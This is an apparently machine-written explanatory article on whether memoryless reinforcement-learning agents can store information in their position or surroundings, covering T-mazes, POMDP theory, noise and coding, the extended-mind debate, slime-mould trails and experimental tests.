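# Whether memoryless reinforcement-learning agents store information in their bodies or surroundings

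## Memoryless policies and why they fail when part of the state is hidden

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent acts on an environment, such as a simulated maze, a video game or a room with a robot arm in it, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Many agents follow a *memoryless policy*, which means they choose each action only from what they observe at that moment. Such an agent keeps no internal record of the past, but its earlier actions have moved it and perhaps altered its surroundings, so what it observes now may partly result from them. In principle, a memoryless agent could therefore leave information about the past in its position, its posture or the objects around it, and act on that information later.

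The case for expecting memoryless agents to fail is still a strong one, and much of it dates from 1994.

### States, observations and policies

At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses the definition of "state" from control theory, which is all the information needed to predict what comes next, given future actions. Knowing earlier states therefore adds nothing to the prediction. A photograph of a chessboard is not quite a state in this sense, because it doesn't show whether a king has already moved, and a player whose king has moved can't castle.

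Many tasks come in episodes. Each episode begins in a state that the environment draws at random from a fixed distribution, and runs until the task ends or the time is up. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic (random) policy gives each action a probability. Training changes the policy, and the weights of a trained neural network depend heavily on past experience. But the weights stay fixed after training, so they cannot record that a light was red in a particular episode. "Memoryless" refers to what happens within an episode. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) gives "reactive" and "Markov" as other names for memoryless policies.

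When the agent observes the whole state, the problem is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state and reward given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. There is usually also a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. In every MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal. By the definition of a state, if two histories lead to the same one, the same actions from then on have the same consequences with the same probabilities. Whatever is best after one history is therefore best after the other, so the agent gains nothing by remembering which one occurred.

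In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only an observation, whose probabilities depend on the environment's state. Two histories can end in the same observation but leave the environment in different states, so the argument for memoryless policies no longer holds. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that has to get from an office to a printer. Once it leaves the office, it will probably be in one of two places that both look like a hall. A memoryless policy must treat them alike, even though the way to the printer is different from each.

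### The T-maze

*Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (Onno Eberhard, AIhub, 2025) describes a standard small example of this failure. An agent enters a one-cell-wide corridor at the left end and sees either red or green. The corridor ends in a junction, where the agent earns its reward by turning up if it saw red and down if it saw green. The junction looks the same in every episode.

Suppose that red and green are equally likely and that the agent gets only one turn. A memoryless policy has a single setting at the junction, the probability *p* of turning up. It succeeds with probability *p* in red episodes and 1 − *p* in green ones, so its average success rate is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, whatever the value of *p*. Always turning up, always turning down and tossing a coin all score 50%. Training can't improve on this without memory, whereas an agent that remembered one bit would score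 100%.

This argument depends on the corridor being one cell wide. The agent sees the colour at the first cell, and its policy may respond to red and green with different actions. But every agent that reaches the junction stands in the same place and sees the same thing, whatever it did on the way. With two lanes, this would not have to be true. In the one-cell-wide corridor, only the agent's arrival time could still differ. An agent could set off at once on green and waste a step on red, and if it could also read a clock at the junction, it would know which way to turn.

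Sources differ on whether a policy that changes with the step number counts as memoryless. Singh and colleagues exclude such policies because they require a memory of elapsed time. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, allow a different rule at every step and still call the policy memoryless. The stricter usage is safer when the question is what an agent carries from one moment to the next, because a step counter inside the agent changes during the episode and affects what the agent does.

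### The results of 1994

Singh and colleagues constructed a small environment in which hiding the state lowers the reward a memoryless agent can earn. It has two states, two actions (A and B), and only one observation, so the agent can never tell which state it is in. In one state, B gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while A gives −R and leaves it where it is. In the other state, A and B swap roles. An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step. A deterministic memoryless agent must always choose the same action, so at best it earns R once and then loses R at every later step. Choosing between A and B at random with equal probability does better, with an average reward of zero per step.

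With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the full state gets an expected return of 10, the best deterministic memoryless policy gets −8, and the coin-flipping policy gets 0. Raising R widens these gaps without limit, so a random memoryless policy can beat every deterministic one by any margin and still fall short of an agent with full sight by any margin. Singh and colleagues also noted that confusing just two states was enough here to make algorithms designed for MDPs fail, though researchers had hoped those algorithms would degrade gracefully as more of the state was hidden.

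Randomness helps in the two-state environment because it lets the agent escape a mistake that a deterministic policy would keep repeating. The same is true of the printer problem. Kaelbling and colleagues report that any deterministic memoryless policy needs an infinite number of steps on average, because from one of the two halls it never reaches the printer. The best random policy goes east with probability 2 − √2, about 0.6, and west otherwise, and eventually gets there. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes randomisation as a way to simulate memory "to a certain extent", but it cannot do so in the T-maze, where the agent gets no second attempt and a coin toss at the junction contains no information about the colour.

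Also in 1994, Michael Littman proved that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy for a POMDP is NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems in a running time that stays manageable as the problems grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Trying every policy soon becomes impractical, because four actions and twenty possible observations already give 4²⁰ policies, more than a trillion. Vlassis and colleagues (2011) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard when policies can choose actions at random.

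The difficulty has a source that bears directly on external storage. A memoryless policy must choose one action per observation, and the worth of an action *a* after an observation *o* is an average over the hidden states that might lie behind it:

value(*o*, *a*) = Σ Pr(*s* | *o*) × value(*s*, *a*), summed over all states *s*.

The weights Pr(*s* | *o*) depend on the agent's behaviour as well as the environment, because behaviour affects which states the agent tends to reach. For example, a T-maze agent that stands still on red and walks on green reaches the junction only in green episodes. For this agent, seeing the junction reveals that the colour was green, so turning down is always correct. It still scores only 50%, because it fails every red episode. Van Zuijlen and Antunes say this dependence is why policy iteration, a standard method for MDPs, does not carry over to POMDPs. In an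 MDP, the method can improve the choices at all steps at once, but in a POMDP, a change at one step alters which states lie behind the observations at later steps. Their algorithm therefore changes one step at a time and recomputes the averages after each change. It guarantees only a policy that no single-step change can improve.

These are worst-case results, and Littman's theorem does not establish how well the best memoryless policy performs once found. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a 2023 benchmark by Cohen and Parmentier in which, on 60% of the problems, memoryless policies came within 20% of the best value achievable using the entire history. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, also observe that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, and there are learning methods that find good ones. The advantage of random policies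 is also less settled than the two-state example suggests. Van Zuijlen and Antunes list several studies in which random policies performed better, but they take Cohen and Parmentier's results as a reason to doubt that this holds in general.

### The usual remedies

The usual response to partial observability is to give the agent an internal memory. The simplest is a window of the last *m* observations. In the T-maze the window must be at least as long as the corridor, and Eberhard reports that the number of samples needed for learning generally grows exponentially with *m*. A recurrent neural network instead keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at every step from their previous values and the new observation, and training determines what those numbers retain. Kaelbling and colleagues noted that such networks worked on simple problems but could settle on poor solutions in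 harder ones. If the agent has a model of the environment, it can maintain a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state, which it revises by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Eberhard and his co-authors propose a memory trace, a running average in which each new observation *y* changes the trace *z* to λ*z* + (1 − λ)*y*, with λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and a trace that starts at zero, the colour at the entrance contributes 0.1 at first and about 0.035 ten steps later, which is small but still detectable. For the T-maze, the number of samples needed to learn with traces grows only polynomially with the length of the corridor.

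### A fixed policy in a changing loop

All these remedies assume that the past can affect the present action only through something carried inside the agent. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) opens by stating that some form of memory is necessary under partial observability, and Eberhard writes much the same. That is correct for the one-cell-wide T-maze, but the definition of a POMDP does not imply that the memory must be inside the agent.

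A memoryless policy has no changing state of its own, but it acts in a loop with the agent's body and surroundings, which do change. The current observation determines the action, or at least its probabilities. The action helps determine the next state of the body and surroundings, and that state determines what the agent observes next. An event at step 3 can therefore influence an action at step 30 even though the policy stores nothing, provided that the agent responded to the event at the time, the response made a lasting difference to the world, and the difference shows up in a later observation.

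A small change to the two-state environment demonstrates this. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent that alternates A and B does well in the original environment. It takes at most one wrong step, so with R = 1 and γ = 0.9 its return is at least 8. A memoryless agent cannot alternate there, because it has no record of its last action. Now suppose that the agent acts by pushing a lever to side A or side B, and that the lever stays where the agent left it and can see it. The policy "push the lever to the other side" is deterministic and memoryless, since it depends only on the current observation, and it alternates perfectly. Action A always leaves the agent in the state where B is rewarded, and B always leaves it in the state where A is rewarded, so from the first push onwards the agent can identify the hidden state from the lever's position. The return rises from −8 to at least 8 without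 any internal memory.

A lasting change to the environment cannot serve as memory if the agent cannot observe it. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a task in which an agent has to reach a cookie while a force pulls it downwards, so that nine out of ten attempts to move up end in a move down. Pressing a button switches the force off, and pressing it again switches the force back on. The change persists after each press, but the force does not appear in the observation. The agent's view from any given cell is therefore the same whether the force is on or off, and no memoryless policy solves the task optimally.

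## How a position can record what an agent has seen

External storage has three conditions, and the button in the cookie task fails only the last of them:

- *Write*: the agent can change some part of the world, and what it observes determines which change it makes.
- *Hold*: the difference lasts until the agent needs the information.
- *Read*: the agent can observe the difference when that moment comes.

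Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2004) give an everyday example in *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*. Someone who wants a reminder could sleep in one of several rooms, each standing for a different activity, and do that activity on waking. Choosing the room writes the record, staying there holds it, and looking around in the morning reads it. Only the sleeper's location differs, so a position can meet all three conditions without any change to the surroundings.

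*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) later built a mathematical theory on the read condition, centered on observations that give information about the past. Toro Icarte and colleagues formally define an external memory in a way that guarantees all three conditions: the agent has special actions for writing, the memory stores what they write, and every observation includes its contents. An agent's position doesn't guarantee them, because the agent also has to move to get where it is going, and the record survives only if that movement doesn't erase it.

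### A mover, a speaker and four targets

In *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Asher and colleagues (2019) constructed a small task in which two agents cooperate on a line of numbered cells. The mover starts at cell 0 and can advance at most five cells per step. It must reach one of four targets, at cells 11 to 14, but it can't see which one. Its partner, the speaker, sees the correct target but not the mover, and can send one token per step, either A or B. One token cannot distinguish four targets, so the speaker sends two, then nothing more. The episode ends when the mover lands on any target. Landing on the correct one earns a reward of 10, and each step carries a penalty of 1.

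The mover chooses its action from its current cell and the current token alone. It seems to need a memory, because the first token has gone when the second arrives, and both have gone by the third step. Zhou and colleagues ran a policy search, which found this solution:

| Target | Tokens | Cell after step 1 | Cell after step 2 | Cell after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | A, A | 4 | 7 | 11 |
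| 12 | A, B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 13 | B, A | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 14 | B, B | 5 | 10 | 14 |

The mover goes to cell 4 if the first token is A and to cell 5 if it is B. When the second token arrives, the mover's cell shows which token came first, so the policy can respond to both. A second token of A moves it three cells forward from cell 4 but four cells forward from cell 5. After two steps, the mover is in a different cell for each of the four messages, and the target is always four cells further on.

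No policy could reach the target in fewer than three steps, even if it knew the target from the start, because two steps of five cells reach only cell 10. The memoryless policy takes three steps, so it earns 10 − 3 = 7 every time. An agent that moved to the same cell after either first token could base its later moves only on the second token. It would reach the correct target half the time and, if a wrong target earns nothing, average 5 − 3 = 2.

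The mover can keep this record and still reach the target on the third step because the distances leave some slack. To reach target 14 on the third step, the mover must be at cell 9 or 10 after the second. For target 11, any cell from 6 to 10 will do. So there are five usable cells for four messages. Zhou and colleagues add that the speaker's code doesn't matter, as long as each target has its own message. Any such code works because the mover can go to cell 5 on whichever first token leaves target 14 possible, and to cell 4 on the other.

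Unlike the sleeper, the mover leaves the cell where it recorded the first token, 4 or 5, one step later. From one of these cells it goes to 7 or 8, and from the other to 9 or 10, so no two messages ever lead to the same cell. An agent can keep a record while moving, as long as two histories that call for different actions later do not put it in the same situation before then.

This is a small task built to make a point. The speaker's code is fixed in advance, so the agents don't have to learn one together. The mover always starts at 0, observes its exact cell and moves without error. The speaker does need memory, or at least a step count, to produce its tokens in the correct order. The example proves that a memoryless policy can perform as well as the best policy with memory, but it gives no evidence of how often ordinary training would find such a memoryless policy.

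Zhou and colleagues named the phenomenon *state-based bookkeeping*, and thought it might explain why memoryless actors were enough in an experiment by Wang, Everett and How. They compared it to the image-translation networks in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017). Those networks turned aerial photographs into maps and hid details of each photograph in a faint pattern in its map.

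### A T-maze with two lanes

The T-maze can show the same mechanism. Suppose the corridor is two cells wide and the agent can see which lane it is in. At the entrance, it takes the upper lane if it sees red and the lower lane if it sees green. In the corridor, it goes straight ahead. At the junction, it turns up from the upper lane and down from the lower one. Each rule uses only the current observation, and the agent now succeeds in every episode instead of half of them.

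If any one of the three conditions is missing, the success rate returns to 50%. If a barrier keeps the agent in one lane whatever the colour, the agent cannot record the colour in its position. If the corridor narrows to a single cell before the junction, both lanes lead to the same place and the record is lost. If the junction looks the same from both lanes, the agent cannot read the record.

Simulated robots have evolved something close to the two-lane solution. Ziemke and Thieme (2002), in *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, used an evolutionary algorithm to train networks that steered a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. A light on one side of a corridor indicated which way the robot should turn at the end. The networks contained a unit that could have served as an internal memory by switching the robot to a different mapping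 from sensors to motors, but in the simplest maze the evolved network never used it. When the light was on the left, the robot followed the left wall to the goal, and when it was on the right, the robot drove on until it faced the far wall of the junction and then turned right.

Because the mapping never changed, the robot's position and heading presumably preserved the information about which side the light had been on until the robot reached the junction. The solution also worked with random errors of up to 10% in motor speed and 5% in direction. In a second maze, where the robot had to turn away from the light's side, the network did switch mappings for one of the two light positions.

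In *Evolving Internal Memory for T-Maze Tasks in Noisy Environments*, Kim used a similar maze but forced the robot to move forward until it reached the junction. The robot could not choose a lane, so it had to keep any information about the light inside its controller. This restriction suited Kim's purpose of counting the internal states that the task requires, though a robot free to steer might need fewer.

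### How much a position can store

The capacity of a position, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of configurations the agent can tell apart. Two lanes store log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is all the T-maze task requires. The four cells the mover may occupy after its second step store 2 bits, and all five usable cells would store about 2.3. Independent features multiply the number of configurations, so their bits add. An agent that can be in either of two lanes and face any of four directions has eight configurations, or 3 bits. A robot arm with seven joints and ten distinguishable settings per joint has 10⁷ postures, or about 23 bits.

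These are upper limits because a configuration is useful only if the agent can reach it after seeing the cue, keep it distinct from the others, observe it later and still do the task from there. An arm that must hold a full cup upright, for example, can use far fewer postures than the calculated limit.

Klyubin and colleagues measured how much information passed through an agent's position. Their agent moved on an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre, and sensed only which neighbouring cell had the strongest signal. It had an internal memory with between 2 and 13 states, and each run began in one of these states at random. At step 15 the experimenters reset the memory. At step 30 they measured how much the memory's final state revealed about its first one, using a quantity called *mutual information*:

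I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

With N equally likely starting states, an agent can recover at most log₂ N bits about which one occurred. Evolution found controllers that recovered some of this information after the agent's internal state was reset. Nothing in the grid had changed, so the information must have passed through the agent's position. This agent was not memoryless, since it had internal states before and after the reset, but at the moment of the reset only its position carried information from before.

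In a companion experiment, one agent could push a box that gave off its own signal. A second agent arrived after the first had left and had to recover the first agent's starting memory state. In nearly all the evolved pairs, the first agent either left the box in the centre or moved it north, east, south or west. If the distance the box travelled carried no information, these five outcomes could store at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Uncertainty about the first agent's starting point reduced how much the pairs transmitted. They transmitted at most 1 bit when it began at a random cell in an 11-by-11 square, and more when it always began at the centre.

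### What noise does to the record

The mover and the two-lane agent always end up where they intend to be, which real bodies do not. Suppose that at each step along the two-lane corridor the agent slips into the other lane with probability *p*. Let *q*(*L*) be the probability that it is in the correct lane after *L* steps. It will be in the correct lane after one more step if it is there now and does not slip, or if it is in the wrong lane and slips back:

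*q*(*L* + 1) = (1 − *p*) *q*(*L*) + *p* (1 − *q*(*L*))

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

*q*(*L* + 1) − ½ = (1 − 2*p*)(*q*(*L*) − ½)

so every step multiplies the agent's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2*p*. The agent starts in the correct lane, which means that *q*(0) = 1 and

*q*(*L*) = (1 + (1 − 2*p*)^*L*) / 2

With a 1% chance of slipping at each step, the agent ends in the correct lane about 91% of the time after 10 steps and about 68% of the time after 50. The lane holds 1 bit of information about the colour at the entrance, about 0.56 bits after 10 steps and about 0.10 bits after 50. In a very long corridor, the success rate approaches 50%, the same as for an agent with only one lane. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding this kind of randomness where designers don't want agents to keep such records.

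A memoryless agent cannot notice that it has slipped. If it saw red and then slipped into the lower lane, it now observes what it would observe if it had seen green and chosen that lane. The policy gives the same action in both cases, so the agent carries on and turns down at the junction. An agent that remembered only its previous observation could notice that it had changed lanes and steer back.

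The corridor behaves like a chain of *binary symmetric channels*, information theory's standard model of a link that flips each bit with a fixed probability *p*. The usual protection against flips is repetition. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) describes a version in which the sender transmits three copies of a bit and the receiver takes the majority. The result is wrong only if at least two copies flip, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 0.0003 when *p* is 0.01.

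Ling and Scarlett (2021), in *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying*, extend this to a bit that passes along a chain of relays. Most of the relays forward each bit as it arrives, just as the agent in the corridor stays in whatever lane it is in. Every fourth relay collects at least three bits and forwards the majority, and a few collect much larger blocks. If each link flips a bit with probability at most 1/48, the error at the far end stays at or below 1/12 however long the chain is. If an agent in the two-lane corridor slips at the same rate, its error approaches ½ as the corridor gets longer.

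A memoryless agent can compare three copies of a bit that it sees at the same moment, but it can't collect three bits over three steps, because each new observation replaces the last one. Suppose an agent records the colour by setting three switches that all stay in view, and each switch has a 1% chance of flipping between one step and the next. The rule "set all three to the majority value" depends only on the current observation. If the agent can apply it at every step, the majority is still correct after 50 steps about 98.5% of the time.

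### Spacing and its cost

An agent can also make the record in a single position more reliable by leaving some of the available room unused. In a corridor with four lanes, for example, it could use only the two outer ones. If it is in an inner lane, it must have slipped, very probably from the nearer outer lane. The rule "from an inner lane, go to the nearer outer lane" is again memoryless. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 1% chance of ending up one lane closer to the opposite wall instead of where it was aiming. Only two slips in a row can then take it to the wrong side, and after 50 steps it is on the correct side about 99.5% of the time, compared with 68% in the two-lane corridor. However, the agent has to move more, because it has an extra lane to cross at the entrance and must move sideways for every correction.

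Control theorists have studied this trade-off in a problem that Witsenhausen published in 1968. A first controller sees the system's state, a single number, exactly and can change it, with a penalty proportional to the square of the change. A second controller sees the result through random noise and tries to bring the state to zero, with a penalty equal to the square of the remaining error. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) describes this as implicit communication, in which one controller informs the other by altering the system itself. A memoryless agent fills both roles at different times. Its actions now must leave the world in a condition that it can interpret later without any other record.

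In *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) analyse a strategy in which the first controller moves the state to the nearest of a series of evenly spaced points, and the second rounds its noisy observation to the nearest point. In one numerical example, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the points are about 9.92 apart. The average penalty is about 0.00082 for the movement and about 0.00007 for the second controller's errors. The best linear strategy, in which each controller acts in proportion to what it observes, has a total penalty of nearly 1.

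The points need to be that far apart so that the second controller rarely confuses them. Halving the spacing would cut the movement cost to a quarter, because that cost grows with the square of the distance, but the second controller would then pick the wrong point whenever the noise exceeded 2.48 instead of 4.96. Its error rate would rise from less than one in a million to about 1.3%, and the average cost of the errors would rise to about 0.3.

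John Doyle, a control theorist, questioned whether the problem matters in practice, since engineers can often connect the two controllers by a separate channel and make signalling through the state unnecessary. Internal memory likewise makes it unnecessary for an agent to record information in its position. But according to Grover and colleagues, Martins found that when the channel is imperfect, strategies that signal only through the state can outperform linear strategies that use the channel. An agent with a small or unreliable internal memory may therefore still gain from storing information in its position.

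## What counts as storing information outside the agent

An agent that turns the right way at the end of a two-lane corridor has not necessarily recorded anything. The layout of the maze may have put it in the correct lane, or the lane may have had no bearing on its turn. Four cases are easy to confuse:

- *Leak*: the environment reveals the past without the agent's help.
- *Unused trace*: the agent's actions leave a trace of the past, but its later actions do not depend on the trace.
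- *Accidental use*: later actions do depend on the trace, but the agent would leave it anyway.
- *Trained storage*: training taught the agent to leave the trace because later actions use it.

The last two both count as external storage because the agent's own actions put the information there and its later actions depend on it. Only trained storage is evidence that a need to remember is enough for an agent to learn to store information externally.

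### Four versions of the two-lane maze

Adding one wall can create a leak. Suppose the wall closes the lower lane in red episodes and the upper lane in green ones. The agent enters whichever lane is open, turns according to its lane and succeeds every time. Its position carries information about the colour to the junction, but an agent that could not see the colour would do equally well.

The agent's lane is an unused trace in a version of the task with no wall and a second light at the junction, which repeats the first light's colour. The agent happens to take the upper lane on red and the lower lane on green, then turns according to the second light. Someone who saw only its lane could tell the colour, but moving the agent to the other lane would not change its turn.

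A third maze has no second light, but a coin lies in the upper lane in red episodes and in the lower lane in green ones. The agent learns to collect the coins and to turn at the junction according to its lane. This is accidental use, because the agent would choose the same lanes if the junction gave no reward.

The original maze has no such extras, so choosing a lane by colour pays only because the turn depends on the lane. A short calculation makes this exact. Let *w* be the probability of taking the upper lane on red minus the probability of taking it on green. Let *r* be the probability of turning up from the upper lane minus the probability of turning up from the lower one. So *w* measures how strongly the agent writes the colour into its position, and *r* how strongly it reads it back. If the agent never slips out of its lane, it turns up more often in red episodes than in green ones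 by *w* × *r*, and

success rate = ½ + ½*wr*

Raising *w* by a small amount raises the success rate by *r*/2 times that amount. If the agent ignores its lane at the junction, *r* is zero and training does not favour one lane rule over another. But a coin worth *c* adds ½*c*(1 + *w*) to the average reward, so writing increases the reward even when *r* is zero.

Storage can also arise without training. There are four deterministic rules for choosing a lane by colour and four for choosing a turn by lane, which makes 16 policies. In four of these, the colour determines the turn by way of the lane; two of the four are right in every episode and two are always wrong. An agent with a policy chosen at random from the 16 therefore has a one in four chance of storing the colour in its lane and using it at the junction, so researchers should compare a trained agent that does this with untrained ones.

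### The extended mind

Philosophers have a related dispute about people. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that some of a person's thinking takes place outside the head. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers proposed that part of the world belongs to the cognitive process when it does something we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head.

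Clark and Chalmers's better-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. He looks up the Museum of Modern Art, finds that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address. They add a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who walks to 51st Street because he once wrote that address down by mistake. The philosopher Brie Gertler points out that the argument has two parts, one about external processing and a more contentious one about external beliefs.

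Clark and Chalmers think four features make the notebook a good case. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he trusts that information automatically, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary. A two-lane agent's position has the first three in a weak sense, because the agent observes its lane at every step and acts on that observation without checking it. It lacks the fourth, unless the agent can be said to accept information consciously.

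Critics object that coupling to a resource does not make the resource part of the mind. A sailor constantly adjusts to the wind, but few people would call the wind part of the sailor's thinking. On this view, Otto's reliance on his notebook proves only that he uses it. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa ask for a "mark of the cognitive", some property that separates cognitive processes from the things they depend on. Clark and Chalmers reply to critics in general that location is the point at issue, so anyone who treats Otto and Inga differently must find a deeper difference between them. This answers critics who appeal only to the skull, but it does not supply the missing mark, and the objection is sound against anyone who concludes that something is part of the mind only because the mind depends on it.

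Clark and Chalmers also consider the objection that external resources are too easily lost. They grant that the brain and body form a portable package, which includes the fingers people count on but not a pocket calculator. But they answer that a resource only has to be reliably there when needed. A robot always carries a record stored in its joint angles, but it can use a mark on the floor only when it can see that part of the floor.

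### A slime mould that avoids its own trail

In *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind* (2021), Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein extend the argument to an organism without a brain, the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which they argue has external memory. They rely on criteria from the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, which *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* condenses to three. A memory must bring value to the organism's decisions, it must be open to change, and some process must select which memories are relevant.

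The evidence comes from *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012). *Physarum* is a single large cell that leaves translucent slime wherever it crawls. The researchers first let cells choose between two arms of a Y-shaped maze with identical food at each end. When other cells from the same laboratory stock had left slime in one arm, 39 of 40 cells chose the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the cells showed no preference.

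The main experiment used a U-shaped trap, a standard test for robots that navigate without a map. Glucose spreading through the agar, the jelly on which the cells moved, drew each cell into the open end of the U, and to reach the source it had to back out and go round. Half the dishes had clean agar. In the other half, slime from earlier cells covered the whole surface, so that a cell's own trail no longer stood out. Within 120 hours, 23 of 24 cells reached the glucose on clean agar, but only 8 of 24 did so on the coated agar. Cells on coated agar also spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered. (In his essay *Memories without brains*, Sims gives the tenfold difference as one in the time taken to reach the goal, which is not what the researchers measured.)

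Reid and colleagues repeated the test without the trap to check whether the coating had slowed the cells or stopped them from sensing the glucose. They found no significant difference in speed, distance or time to the goal between 13 cells on clean agar and 16 on coated agar, and one cell failed in each group. The coating therefore hindered cells in the trap, where a cell needed information about where it had been. Unlike the trap, the Y-maze tested cells with arms they had never visited, so their avoidance must have come from the slime in front of them and not from an internal record of having been there.

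The trail clearly meets the criterion of value, since far more cells escaped when they could use it. It also changes as the cell moves. Selection is harder to judge. The cells ignored slime when there was no clean alternative, and Sims describes a 2013 follow-up in which they crossed it to reach egg yolk, a richer food. He takes this to show that new information can overwrite the memory. But the slime was still there after the cell had crossed it, so the change was in the cell's response. The result is better evidence of selection than of a changeable record.

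The experiments rule out an unused trace, and they rule out a leak in the main test because the cells laid the useful trails themselves. They do not distinguish accidental use from the evolutionary counterpart of trained storage, because *Physarum* leaves slime everywhere it crawls and might do so even if no cell ever avoided it. Sims suggests that natural selection may have acted on both the use of the trails and their chemical content, but neither experiment tests this.

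### Which parts of the dispute concern behaviour

Some of these disagreements would remain even if we knew exactly how the organism or agent behaves. *Slime Mould, Extended Mind and Stigmergy* (2012), a blog post, accepts Adams and Aizawa's complaint about the mark of the cognitive and classes the slime trails as *stigmergy*, in which traces left by earlier behaviour guide later behaviour. Sims and Kiverstein call the same trails extended cognition. Both descriptions predict the same result, 39 of 40 cells in the clean arm.

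Sims holds that slime becomes a memory only when a cell uses it, and that the memory belongs to that cell even if another cell left the trail. Assigning the memory to the cell that left the trail instead would not change any prediction. But it does matter for behaviour that a cell responds to slime it did not lay. A memoryless policy can be influenced in the same way, because it cannot distinguish its own mark from an identical one made by another agent.

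Clark and Chalmers would deny that the remaining question is only about words. They say that calling cognition extended changes how scientists should study it, because methods once reserved for inner processes then apply to the surroundings. That advice is useful even to someone who rejects their conclusion about minds. Someone predicting an agent's behaviour needs to know whether its surroundings carry information about the past, whether the agent put that information there, whether its later actions depend on it, and whether the agent would keep storing it if it no longer needed to.

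### Tests that separate the four cases

Each of these questions has an experiment to match, and the four mazes give different patterns of results:

| Maze | Can an observer infer the colour from the lane? | Does the lane follow the colour the agent sees? | Does the turn follow the lane if someone moves the agent? | Does writing stop when the need does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall forces the lane (leak) | Yes | No | Yes | Agent never wrote |
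| Second light at the junction (unused trace) | Yes | Yes | No | Writing occurs without a need |
| Coins in the lanes (accidental use) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original maze (trained storage) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if writing has a cost |

An experimenter can test for stored information by training a classifier to guess the colour at the entrance from what the agent observes at the junction. In all four mazes the classifier could guess correctly every time, so a high score shows only that the information is present. A low score can be more informative, because no memoryless agent can turn correctly more often than the best possible guess from its current observation allows. If that guess is no better than chance, the agent has no usable record. But a particular classifier may do worse than the best possible guess, so a low score could mean only that the classifier was too weak.

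To detect a leak, the experimenter changes only the cue, showing the agent green at the entrance in an otherwise red episode. If the agent still ends up in the upper lane, the maze caused that. If it changes lanes, its own response to the colour stored the information.

*Moving the body or altering the mark.* Halfway along the corridor in a red episode, the experimenter moves the agent from the upper lane to the lower one. An agent that relies on its lane now turns down, as Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. An agent that remembers the colour internally or reads a second light still turns up. To test an external mark, the experimenter erases it or replaces it with the mark from a different history. The slime in the Y-maze was a false record planted in this way.

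This test shows that later behaviour depends on the record, but not what wrote the record. It can also mislead if the move puts the agent somewhere unfamiliar. The lower lane avoids this problem because the agent goes there in every green episode, but a robot arm moved into a posture it has never held might fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Lifting the agent and returning it to the same place checks whether the disturbance alone changes its behaviour.

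If an agent uses its lane to store information, its success rate in the original maze should fall to 50% when it cannot see its lane at the junction. Hiding the lane may also make it harder for the agent to steer, so the experiment needs a matching task that requires no memory, like the slime-mould test without the trap. If the agent recovers after further training, it may have begun storing the information elsewhere, such as in its arrival time when a clock is visible.

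Random slips between lanes should reduce the agent's success by an amount that can be predicted from the slip rate and the length of the corridor alone. A match with that prediction across several lengths and slip rates is better evidence than a single drop in performance, which could occur because the task became harder in some other way. Noise can remove certainty without removing much information. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* compares an environment with a noisy copy in which no observation guarantees that a particular earlier one occurred. A lane that still identifies the colour 99% of the time meets that condition if the noise setting is small enough, yet it holds about 0.92 of the original 1 bit.

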